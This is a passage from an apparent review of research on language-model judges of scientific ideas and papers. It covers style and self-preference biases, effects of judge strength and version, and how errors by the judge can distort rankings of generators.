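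Agreement on individual pairs was also low. Expert 1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in 22% of cases, but two raters with such opposite leanings would agree in about 18% by chance. Cohen's kappa was only 0.03 to 0.06 across the four expert-judge pairings, so a judge's preference is almost no help in predicting which question an expert would prefer. The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.21, so their verdicts are themselves a weak standard.

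### What "narrow" means

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and read like small changes to the background paper. One background paper was about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.5's question was how to modify AlphaZero to play shogi well under a special rule about kings that reach the far side of the board. The reference question was how to build tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, into the training of language models that reason. Both experts chose the reference question, but both judges chose the one about shogi.

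The judges' rubric helps explain this. It reserves the highest originality score for a framing that doesn't appear in the background at all. If the AlphaZero paper never discusses the special rule, the shogi question qualifies on a literal reading. The rubric has no criterion for how much anyone would learn from the answer.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then measured narrowness directly, on a "source-boundedness" scale from 0, for a question about a broader problem, to 3, for a question that directly tests or adjusts the background paper's own contribution. This time they counted the broadest of the five generated questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still rated GPT-5.5's question as narrower than the reference in 61% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 48%. Counting the broadest of five makes the generator look less narrow, so this result is stronger evidence than the novelty wins. The judges can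 recognise a narrow question when prompted to rate narrowness, but they don't give it a lower novelty rating.

Text similarity doesn't capture narrowness, because a question can use the background's central concepts to open a new direction, or pursue a detail that the background barely mentions. When the researchers measured semantic distance, the references were slightly closer to the background than the generated questions were.

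Sinhahajari and colleagues also claim that the experts' views on non-obviousness correlate strongly with narrowness, but the evidence for that is thin. Expert 1 chose the question that a judge rated as broader in 72% to 76% of cases, while Expert 2 did so in only 46% to 50%. Both judges found the reference broader in at least 82% of the 50 cases, and Expert 1 chose the reference in 78%, so their choices were bound to overlap substantially. By chance alone, the match would be about 66% to 71% for Expert 1 and 48% to 53% for Expert 2.

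The instructions to the generators may have caused some of the narrowness, because they required specific, answerable questions and prohibited themes from outside the supplied text. The reference papers had no such restriction, so they could draw on themes such as language models, which are outside the AlphaZero paper.

When the researchers removed these instructions and ran Gemini 3.1 Pro again, its source-boundedness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the references'. The Gemini judge gave the broader questions less credit for originality, with the score falling from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the reference in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. Narrowness therefore explains part of the disagreement between the experts and the judges, but probably not all of it.

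### What RQ-Bench can't settle

The references had some advantages too. They come from published, highly cited papers, while nobody knows which of the generated questions would lead to a good paper. The model that reconstructed them had information about what each paper went on to contribute. An expert who follows the field may have recognised some of the references despite the blinding.

In RQ-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro worded the references, generated competing questions and judged both. If it favours its own wording, this would have helped the references and hidden part of the judges' preference for generated questions. More importantly, a model worded both questions in every comparison. RQ-Bench therefore compares a model's choice of question with a human's, and doesn't test whether judges prefer the way models write.

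The benchmark also does not show whether the judges' error grows with the generator's strength. Win rates rose by 40 percentage points from Qwen3-30B to GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparative judge, and by 22 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is roughly the order expected from the models' general ability, although the study does not measure their accuracy at this task. Even an accurate judge would give stronger generators more wins if their questions were better.

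To tell whether higher ratings reflect better questions or growing error by the judge, we would need expert ratings of questions that weak and strong generators wrote under the same instructions. In the main test, the experts rated only GPT-5.5's questions. The later test used Gemini 3.1 Pro with looser instructions, so it changed both the generator and the prompt.

### Model-written papers and polished prose

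In an early study, *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, and between academic papers, described by either a human or a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the items described by a model.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, extended the question to whole papers. They had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords as each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. To save money, the generator predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the judges could not tell this from the text. The researchers capped the reported improvements at those in the matching human paper. All three judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) still scored the model-written papers higher on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10.

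The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the judges had most favoured the model-written paper and had two annotators with graduate training compare the papers in each pair. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 verdicts (56.7%) and the model-written paper in 10 (33.3%). This sample is too small to establish that people prefer the human-written papers. Choosing the most extreme pairs also makes disagreement between annotators and judges more likely, because a large gap in the judges' scores is partly due to chance.

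The polishing test in *LLM-REVal* is more informative because it keeps the content the same. When a language model rewrote 40% of the human papers' text while preserving the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The acceptance threshold was 6, so a rise of that size could be enough to get a borderline paper accepted. The model-written papers used more varied vocabulary than the human ones but were shorter, so length doesn't explain why the judges preferred them.

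The judges also scored papers that exposed failures, risks or unfairness 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had given both the same scores. The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them undervalue negative findings.

Figures can also raise scores. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Two models that read only the text scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.5 to 0.9 points in every group. Figures do contain real information, but when a paper is bad, that information should sometimes lower its score.

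Apparent favouritism can also come from leniency towards weak papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences and estimated from word frequencies which texts had help from a language model. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and gave model-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher. But the model-assisted papers were weaker on average, and model-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers of both kinds. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the 0.38-point difference between these gaps shrank to about 0.10, and among accepted papers it was no longer statistically significant.

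Reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human help fit the same explanation. Almost all their ratings were between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality, so the weakest papers gained most. Any judge with a narrow range of scores therefore seems to favour a weak generator. However, this leniency can only narrow the gap in scores between a better paper and a worse one. It can't make the worse paper score higher, and it doesn't explain why polishing raised the scores of papers whose content hadn't changed.

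### The same idea in fifteen versions

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated style more systematically. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, takes 600 ideas from conference papers and presents each in 15 versions written by DeepSeek-V3. Some versions change only the presentation by adding words, grand visions, confidence, claims of novelty or promises of practical use. Others change the substance. A "hollow" version removes the supporting content but keeps the persuasive language, a "flawed" version introduces an error in logic, and an "enriched" version adds real information. Mixed versions change both, for example by presenting a hollow idea in visionary language.

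A plain version of the earlier greenhouse-lamp idea might describe training the program on leaves under one lamp and testing it under three others. A grand version would open with a promise to protect the world's harvests, then describe the same test. A hollow version would include the promise but no test.

Judges scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this under three conditions: with no literature, with papers from the idea's field, and with papers retrieved for that idea. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures.

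The Style Bias Index is the average size of

|(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels, so the index is the absolute difference between a styled version's score and a neutral paraphrase's score. Lower is better. If the paraphrase earns a 6, a grand version that earns a 7 and one that earns a 5 both contribute 1. The index therefore measures how much scores change with style, but not whether hype raises them. A judge whose scores fluctuate at random would also have an index above zero.

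The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores strictly higher, for example when the plain version scores above the hollow one. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language scores strictly higher than a poor idea in persuasive language. Ties count as failures in both. All three measures are needed because a judge can get a perfect style index by giving everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model tuned to review papers, came close to doing so. When its prompt included papers from the idea's field, its style index was 0.08, but its Substance Recognition Rate and Adversarial Win Rate were both zero.

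The table gives each general-purpose judge's average over the three literature settings, first when it judged the text directly and then with Ji and colleagues' style extractor.

| Judge | Style index, direct | Style index, extractor | Substance recognition, direct | Substance recognition, extractor | Adversarial wins, direct | Adversarial wins, extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 80% | 89% | 90% | 95% |
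| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 14% | 57% | 12% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 46% | 88% | 57% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 62% | 69% | 63% | 83% |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.50 | 50% | 76% | 55% | 90% |

When judging directly, the average judge ranked the idea with better substance higher only half the time, but judges differed enormously. Ties probably account for some of the failures, especially for Qwen3.5-27B, whose scores changed little. Giving judges more literature didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2's substance recognition fell from 76% with no literature to 40% with papers retrieved for the idea, and its style index also fell, which suggests that its scores became more uniform.

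The style index probably overstates the bias, partly because it includes clarity, a score that should change when the writing changes. Clarity moved most, by 1.19 points, followed by feasibility at 0.70. If the five criteria count equally, the other three (novelty, significance and rigour) moved by only about 0.31 points on average. Human annotators also found that about 7% of the rewrites they checked had changed the scientific content.

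Even modest shifts in ratings can change which ideas a laboratory picks. Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30.

### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues first instructed the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. This raised average substance recognition only from 50% to 55% and left the style index about the same. Their extractor adds a separate step in which a small model writes a report on the idea's style, how far that style departs from neutral presentation, and what the judge should avoid rewarding. The judge then receives this report with the original text. For a wordy proposal, the report might include an instruction to ignore the elaboration.

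The researchers trained the extractor by running the judge on each idea twice, once with an ideal style report and once with the extractor's own report. They adjusted the extractor until the judge's two sets of output probabilities were close. This training was necessary because the judges began to overcorrect when a strong general-purpose model wrote the reports without it. Adversarial wins rose to 85%, but the style index nearly doubled to 1.00.

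The trained extractor mainly helps judges recognise substance. It reduces the style index only slightly on average, and that reduction comes entirely from the two smaller judges. The index rose for Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their scores depended more on style than before, even though they became better at telling good ideas from poor ones. A single model wrote the test versions to fixed recipes, so hype from another generator, or from an author who knows about the extractor, may be harder to recognise. None of the judges was a leading model of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how much style affects the strongest current judges.

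### Short cards and long blueprints

Detail is harder to classify than hype, because it can be part of an idea's substance. *InsightPro* offers a useful comparison, because its system describes the same core idea at two levels of detail. It first writes an "idea card" with a problem, a proposed mechanism and a brief plan for testing it, then expands the card into a "research blueprint" with technical details, examples and a fuller plan. The table shows the average scores for ideas that a single GPT-6 Astra agent produced.

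| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra judge: card | GPT-6 Astra judge: blueprint | Claude Opus 5.5 judge: card | Claude Opus 5.5 judge: blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness (1–5) | 3.58 | 4.12 | 3.47 | 3.80 |
| Contribution (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Importance (1–5) | 4.12 | 3.96 | 3.24 | 3.09 |
| Novelty against the literature (0–100) | 57.7 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

Soundness rose by 0.54 and 0.33 points, while contribution barely changed and importance fell slightly. Ideas from a group of agents followed the same pattern. Both judges can therefore at least partly separate a contribution's value from the length of its description. But novelty against the literature also rose by two to three points, although the core idea was the same. *InsightPro* suggests that a fuller description makes differences from earlier work easier to see. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because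 the agents could look up further literature while writing a blueprint, and the evaluators retrieved new evidence before scoring it.

The gain in soundness is large enough to change how systems rank. The GPT-6 Astra judge rated the single agent's cards less sound than the proposals of six of the nine rival systems, but rated the same agent's blueprints sounder than the proposals of all nine. Comparing one system's summaries with another's full plans may mostly measure the difference in format.

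### When detail deserves credit

Whether a judge should reward detail depends on the criterion and the detail's content. Detail is often essential for judging soundness, because a judge can't assess a control group that the proposal doesn't mention. If the greenhouse-lamp proposal adds that the team will photograph each leaf under all four lamps, the leaves can't differ between lamps, so the proposal should get a higher soundness score. That detail shouldn't raise the importance score, and it should raise the novelty score only if it reveals a real difference from earlier work. A paragraph on how much the world depends on its harvests shouldn't raise the soundness score.

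Detail is also weaker evidence of careful thought when a language model supplies it. A human author who specifies the sample size, the controls and the likely failures has usually spent time on the problem. A model can produce all of these in seconds, even for a bad idea, so the judge has to check whether the details fit together, not just whether they are present.

Evaluators can reduce this bias by putting every idea into the same template before scoring, as Schopf and Färber did for their novelty benchmark. A template removes most differences in length and tone, but it can also remove the experimental detail that makes a proposal scientifically sound. For soundness, a better check is to score each proposal again with the added detail replaced by padding of the same length. If the padded version gains as much as the detailed one, the gain comes from length.

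## How the judge's own strength changes its ratings

The clearest way to study the effect of a judge's strength is to keep the work fixed and change only the judge. This can change the level of the scores, the ranking of the items, and the agreement with experts. Suppose experts give four proposals the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 7, 6 and 8, for a correlation of 0.8 with the experts. A new judge that gives 4, 6, 5 and 7 is one point stricter, but its ranking and its correlation with the experts are the same. Another that gives 5, 6, 7 and 8 has the same average as the original judge, but it swaps the middle two proposals, which raises the correlation to 1. So a change in level is not evidence that a judge is better or worse, and a change in ranking can be an improvement.

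### Five judges and three experts

*InsightPro* reports the most direct test on research ideas. The test used 72 ideas, one from each of six idea-generating systems in each of 12 areas of AI research, with the systems' names removed. Three experts and five models scored the ideas on contribution, importance, conceptual novelty, novelty against the literature, soundness and proposal quality.

Averaged over these six criteria, the judges' correlation with the experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest judge, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. The correlation between experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts at least as closely as they agreed with each other on every criterion except soundness. In the large survey of scientists, which used older judges, no judge's correlation exceeded 0.35.

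GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 puts it on a par with an expert if it was measured against individual experts, who correlate with each other at 0.57. If it was measured against the average of the three experts, which is less noisy, the same judge would correlate with a single expert at only about 0.50.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote all 72 ideas. A constant bonus for its own work wouldn't affect a correlation, but the model may interpret its own writing better than other models do. The weaker judges may have done badly because they are poor judges in general, or because a stronger model wrote these ideas.

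The sample is also small, with 72 ideas, so a correlation of 0.59 on a single criterion has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.72. The comparison between judges is somewhat more reliable than that interval suggests, because they all rated the same ideas. But only one of the five judges was a leading model, so the result for leading models rests on that judge alone. The ideas also kept the format of the system that produced them, so some of the agreement may come from experts and judges recognising the better systems rather than the better ideas.

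### Same text, different scores

Changing the judge can shift scores a lot even when neither judge is clearly stronger. In *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave generators biomedical abstracts with the conclusion removed and had them write a new conclusion. A judge then scored from 0 to 100 how closely it matched the original. The table shows scores on three of the five criteria from two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

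| Generator | Meaning, GPT-5.4-mini | Meaning, Gemini 3 Flash | Style, GPT-5.4-mini | Style, Gemini 3 Flash | No contradiction, GPT-5.4-mini | No contradiction, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 81.8 | 96.6 |

Scores for meaning, contradictions and numerical consistency were 10 to 15 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash as judge than with GPT-5.4-mini, while scores for style barely changed. GPT-5.4 came first on all five criteria with both judges. Of the other two generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash on every criterion when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, but on only two when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and its own conclusions were among those it rated.

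Comparing scores from different judges is risky. If one paper reported the 73.2 given by GPT-5.4 and another reported the 82.6 given by Gemini 3 Flash, a reader would rank the two generators in the wrong order.

These rankings compare only three generators, each averaged over thousands of abstracts. Rankings of individual proposals are much less stable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals from SoundnessBench. They measured how far the overall level of scores shifted between versions on the main pool of proposals, in standard deviations of the scores, and the gap between each version's scores for 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals.

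| Replacement | Shift in level | Kendall's tau, old and new | Top 30% replaced | Clean–flawed separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-27B → 3.6-27B | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3-27B → 4-31B | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 0.73 → 0.24 |

Two of these three became more lenient in the newer version, although evaluators often assume that newer judges are stricter. The Gemma shift could be chance. Commercial models also differed in both directions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the main pool, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model on a smaller test set.

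Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because a model's output is partly random. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version twice, its selection changed between runs. Switching versions added 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma's average rating shifted only slightly, but the new version scored the third of proposals that human reviewers ranked weakest 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A more accurate judge would change its scores in this way, so Gemma's change in ranking looks like progress.

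The Mistral update had the opposite effect. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones. The model could therefore assess the proposals but failed to turn its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't appear when the model reviewed code.

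Differences in knowledge explain little of the change in ratings between judge versions. Giving the old and new judges the same list of facts for each proposal changed the gap between their scores by less than 0.15 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had a similar effect. But the lists covered few of the proposals' known flaws, so evidence written by experts might change the gap more.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on proposals of known quality before switching to a new judge. The evaluator checks whether the new scores bunch on one value, then whether the proposals' order has changed more than it would in a rerun. Adjusting the level of the scores makes sense only if the new judge passes both checks.

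### Which upgrades improved accuracy

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested two ways of upgrading a judge, using the same responses throughout. They compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. The judges chose the better answer in pairs that people had already labelled. The pairs came from LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead a judge), PandaLM (894 general pairs) and Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs on which users had voted).

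Three steps on each of the two paths, tested on three datasets, gave 18 comparisons. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain after correction for the number of tests, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. One was on Chatbot Arena and the other was on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3%, which is below chance, to 61.7%. Each MiniMax release changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points from the previous one.

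Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMBar and 6 on Chatbot Arena, but on PandaLM accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. PandaLM still had room for improvement, since even the best judge agreed with the human annotators much less than the annotators agreed with each other. When Yang and colleagues added two judges from other families, a different judge came first on each of the three datasets.

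These tests show that the benefit of upgrading the judge depends on the task, so a higher rank on a general leaderboard is a weak reason to choose a model to judge scientific work. However, none of the datasets contains research ideas, and the tests could have missed small gains.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer

Models that are better at a task might be better judges of it, but a model can be good at one and not the other. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as when anyone can multiply two prime numbers to confirm a factorisation that took a computer hours to find. A judge can also misgrade a problem it is able to solve, because a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead it. This happened when GPT-4 graded mathematics problems it could solve.

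Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge answers to them. They measured each model's solving ability by its success rate over 64 attempts per problem. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference to judging. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones the relationship depended on a threshold. As problems became harder, judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. GPT-4o was no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering answers to the easiest and hardest problems.

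*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Eleven judges answered a set of questions themselves, then marked answers from three generally weaker models as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, marked answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Answer being judged | Judge solved the question | Judge got the question wrong |
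|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 74% |
| Incorrect | 60% | 31% |

The judge graded both right and wrong answers more accurately on questions it could answer itself. But even on those questions, it accepted 40% of the wrong answers. All 11 judges marked more answers correct than were actually correct.

The study's headline measure, F1, exaggerates how much knowing the answer helps a judge. The same judge's F1 for recognising correct answers was 89 out of 100 on questions it had solved and 33 on the others. But F1 also depends on how many of the submitted answers are correct. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has an F1 of 86 if 90 of 100 answers are correct, but 42 if only 20 are. Questions that a judge can't solve are usually hard for the other models too, so fewer of the submitted answers are correct, which lowers F1 even if the judge is no worse at telling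 right answers from wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly, controlling for whether the submitted answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset and never reached 0.5. They conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability. That seems too strong, because the judge in the table has a correlation of only 0.28 but was nearly twice as likely to catch a wrong answer when it had solved the question.

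Adding the judge's own answer to the prompt as a reference raised these correlations by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it also improved judging by models that could answer more than half the questions themselves. It didn't help weaker models, since a wrong reference can lead a judge to reject a correct answer.

The closest equivalent for research ideas is in *InsightPro*, where ranking the five models by their agreement with experts as judges gave the same order as ranking them by their scores as generators. However, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the generator scores, not experts, so the result links good judging to producing ideas that strong models rate highly.

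### How long a trained judge stays useful

Many evaluators fine-tune a small model as a judge by training it further on examples of judging. Such a judge can match a much larger model, but its training examples contain answers from the generators available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when better generators arrive.

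The researchers sorted nine generators by their accuracy on competition-style mathematics problems into four weak ones, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five strong ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They trained three base models by three methods, once on the weak generators' answers and once on the strong generators'.

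All nine judges trained on weak generators' answers did worse on strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop alone doesn't prove that their training was out of date, because the strong generators' mistakes may be harder to spot. Retraining provides better evidence because the test stays the same. Judges trained on strong generators' answers beat those trained on weak generators' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points when both judged strong generators' answers. Judges that only imitated a teacher model's correct verdicts gained at most 2.0 points, while those that also learned from incorrect verdicts gained at least 4.0.

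Retraining did little harm to performance on the weak generators' older answers, where the updated judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers, rather than training from scratch, recovered nearly all of the benefit for two of the three base models and about half for the third.

New questions hurt the judges' performance even more than new generators did. In 17 of 18 cases, judges did worse on questions that were absent from their training, typically by almost 5 points and by as much as 10. This matters for judges of science because nearly every idea they rate is new to them. The reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' preferences could become less reliable over time in the same way, although Singh and colleagues tested only questions with known answers.

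### What a stronger judge does and does not fix

Stronger judges are less easily swayed by superficial features. On LLMBar, reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. A measure of bias towards answers padded with irrelevant text fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 across their eight main judges between accuracy and how often the order changed the verdict. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. Even MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so evaluators still need to run both orders even with a strong judge.

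Greater strength has helped judges less with rating soundness. The experts in *InsightPro* also agreed least with each other on this criterion, so even a better judge would still disagree with some of them.

Leading judges still disagree. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rated the importance of ideas from 11 systems that used GPT-6 Astra as their generator. GPT-6 Astra's scores averaged 3.5 out of 5 and Opus 5.5's averaged 3.0. The two judges agreed on the top two systems and the bottom one, but GPT-6 Astra ranked ResearchAgent, an earlier idea-generating system, fourth, while Opus 5.5 ranked it tenth. Many of the middle scores were close together, so small differences in judgement could produce large changes in rank.

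The two judges still differed when they had a published paper as a reference. In another *InsightPro* test, systems wrote proposals from older literature, and both judges compared the same proposals with papers published later. For the IdeaScientist system, GPT-6 Astra found a proposal with the same research direction as the later paper in 67% of cases, and Opus 5.5 did so in 40%.

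## What happens when generator and judge differ in strength

When the work stays fixed, any change in its ratings comes from the judge. When the generator changes as well, a higher rating can mean that the work is better or that the judge makes more mistakes in the new generator's favour. A short formula separates these two effects.

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each idea, and a share s of a generator's ideas is in fact sound. Call the judge's true acceptance rate TA and its false acceptance rate FA. The share of all ideas that it accepts is then

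p = s × TA + (1 − s) × FA

If 60 of 100 ideas are sound, a judge that accepts 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the flawed ones accepts 54 sound ideas and 8 flawed ones, so its overall acceptance rate p is 62%. Graded scores work the same way, with the average scores of sound and flawed ideas replacing the acceptance rates TA and FA.

The formula can also be written as p = FA + s × (TA − FA). If a judge has the same TA and FA for every generator, and TA is higher than FA, the generator with the larger share of sound ideas always gets the higher acceptance rate, but its lead in acceptance rate is smaller than its lead in sound ideas. The average SoundnessBench judge's TA and FA were about 18 percentage points apart under the standard prompt. With that judge, a generator whose share of sound proposals was 10 points higher would have an acceptance rate less than 2 points higher.

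Rankings can go wrong when TA and FA differ between generators, and both rates can depend on the strength gap. A stronger generator avoids the obvious mistakes, so a weaker judge may lack the knowledge to catch the flaws that remain, which raises FA. The judge may also be unable to follow the steps behind the generator's sound ideas, which lowers TA, or the generator may explain those ideas better, which raises TA.

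### How a ranking can reverse

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Generator A proposes modest ideas, 60% of which are sound. Generator B writes better and proposes more ambitious ideas, but only 50% of them are sound.

| Case | s | TA | FA | Observed acceptance, p | Share of accepted ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 87% |
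| B, same error rates as A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 82% |
| B, flaws are harder to spot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 64% |
| B, judge can't follow some sound ideas | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 75% |
| B, both problems | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 55% |

With equal error rates, A correctly comes first. If the judge accepts half of B's flawed ideas, B overtakes A even though fewer of its ideas are sound. An FA of 0.34 for B would be enough for a tie. If the judge instead rejects sound ideas that it can't follow, B drops to 0.40 and looks far worse than it is. The judge's errors can therefore raise or lower B's rating.

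In the last row the two problems cancel, and B gets the same acceptance rate it would have had with A's error rates. But the judge accepts sound and flawed ideas at almost the same rate, and a laboratory that tested the accepted ones would waste nearly half its experiments.

Real judges can come close to this. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 96% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones on questions it could answer itself. On the other questions, it accepted 74% of correct answers and 69% of incorrect ones. If a generator were right 60% of the time on both sets, the judge would accept 74% of its answers on the first and 72% on the second, but the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 78% to 62%.

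A stronger generator will often also produce a larger share of sound ideas. If 70% of B's ideas were sound, B should lead A by 10 points, but it would lead by 16 if the judge accepted half of B's flawed ideas.

An observed acceptance rate isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies, because it is one number and there are three unknowns. The rise in win rates from weak to strong generators in RQ-Bench is ambiguous for the same reason. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both acceptance rates in the estimate and lets them vary across outputs, but notes that most existing evaluations don't explicitly model the judge's errors.

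### Stronger generators' errors are harder to spot

The best evidence that FA rises with the generator's strength comes from questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues had each of their 15 models judge answers from all 15, so the same judges rated weak and strong generators. As generators became stronger, judges rejected a substantially smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of their correct ones.

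Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong answers. This makes it less likely that the result is due to difficulty rather than to the kind of errors strong models make. Difficulty was a possible explanation because a strong generator gets the easy problems right, so its wrong answers come mostly from hard ones.

The effect is large enough to narrow the differences between generators. When only the answers GPT-4o accepted were counted, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. Part of this reduction would occur even if the filter had identical error rates on both models. For example, a filter that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones would raise accuracies of 50% and 60% to 75% and 82%, shrinking the gap by about a third. The rest of the reduction is consistent with the filter catching a larger share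 of the weaker model's mistakes.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a similar result for programming. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems, then judged whether each program would pass each test. The researchers ran the programs to check these judgments. They called a program hard to judge if the 12 judges' average accuracy on its tests was below 70%.

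Judges tended to be less accurate on failing programs from generators with higher pass rates (rank correlation −0.71 across the 12 generators). GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, and 65% of its failures were in programs that were hard to judge. Gemma 3 4B's programs passed 48%, and 19% of its failures were in programs that were hard to judge. In one exception, Qwen 3 4B passed fewer tests than Qwen 3 235B (67% against 83%), but a larger share of its failures were in hard-to-judge programs (49% against 44%).

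This measure is less direct than the one Zhou and colleagues used. It counts verdicts on all of a program's tests, so a judge that wrongly rejects passing tests also makes a program look hard to judge. It supports the claim that stronger generators' failures are harder to judge, but on its own it can't show how much of that difficulty comes from false acceptance.

### Changing who writes the mistakes

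In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) held the questions constant and changed only the author of the errors. The questions came from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. Each item paired a correct answer with one containing a planted error, and the judge had to pick the better answer. The error was a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification.

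GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new ones for 200 of the items with the same instructions, all seven judges did worse. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for fabricated facts and for the average of five measures, which are the four types of error and how often the judge picked the correct answer in both orders.

| Judge | Fabricated facts | Average of five measures |
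|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −40 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | −38 | −24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −37 | −24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −31 | −16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −30 | −13 |
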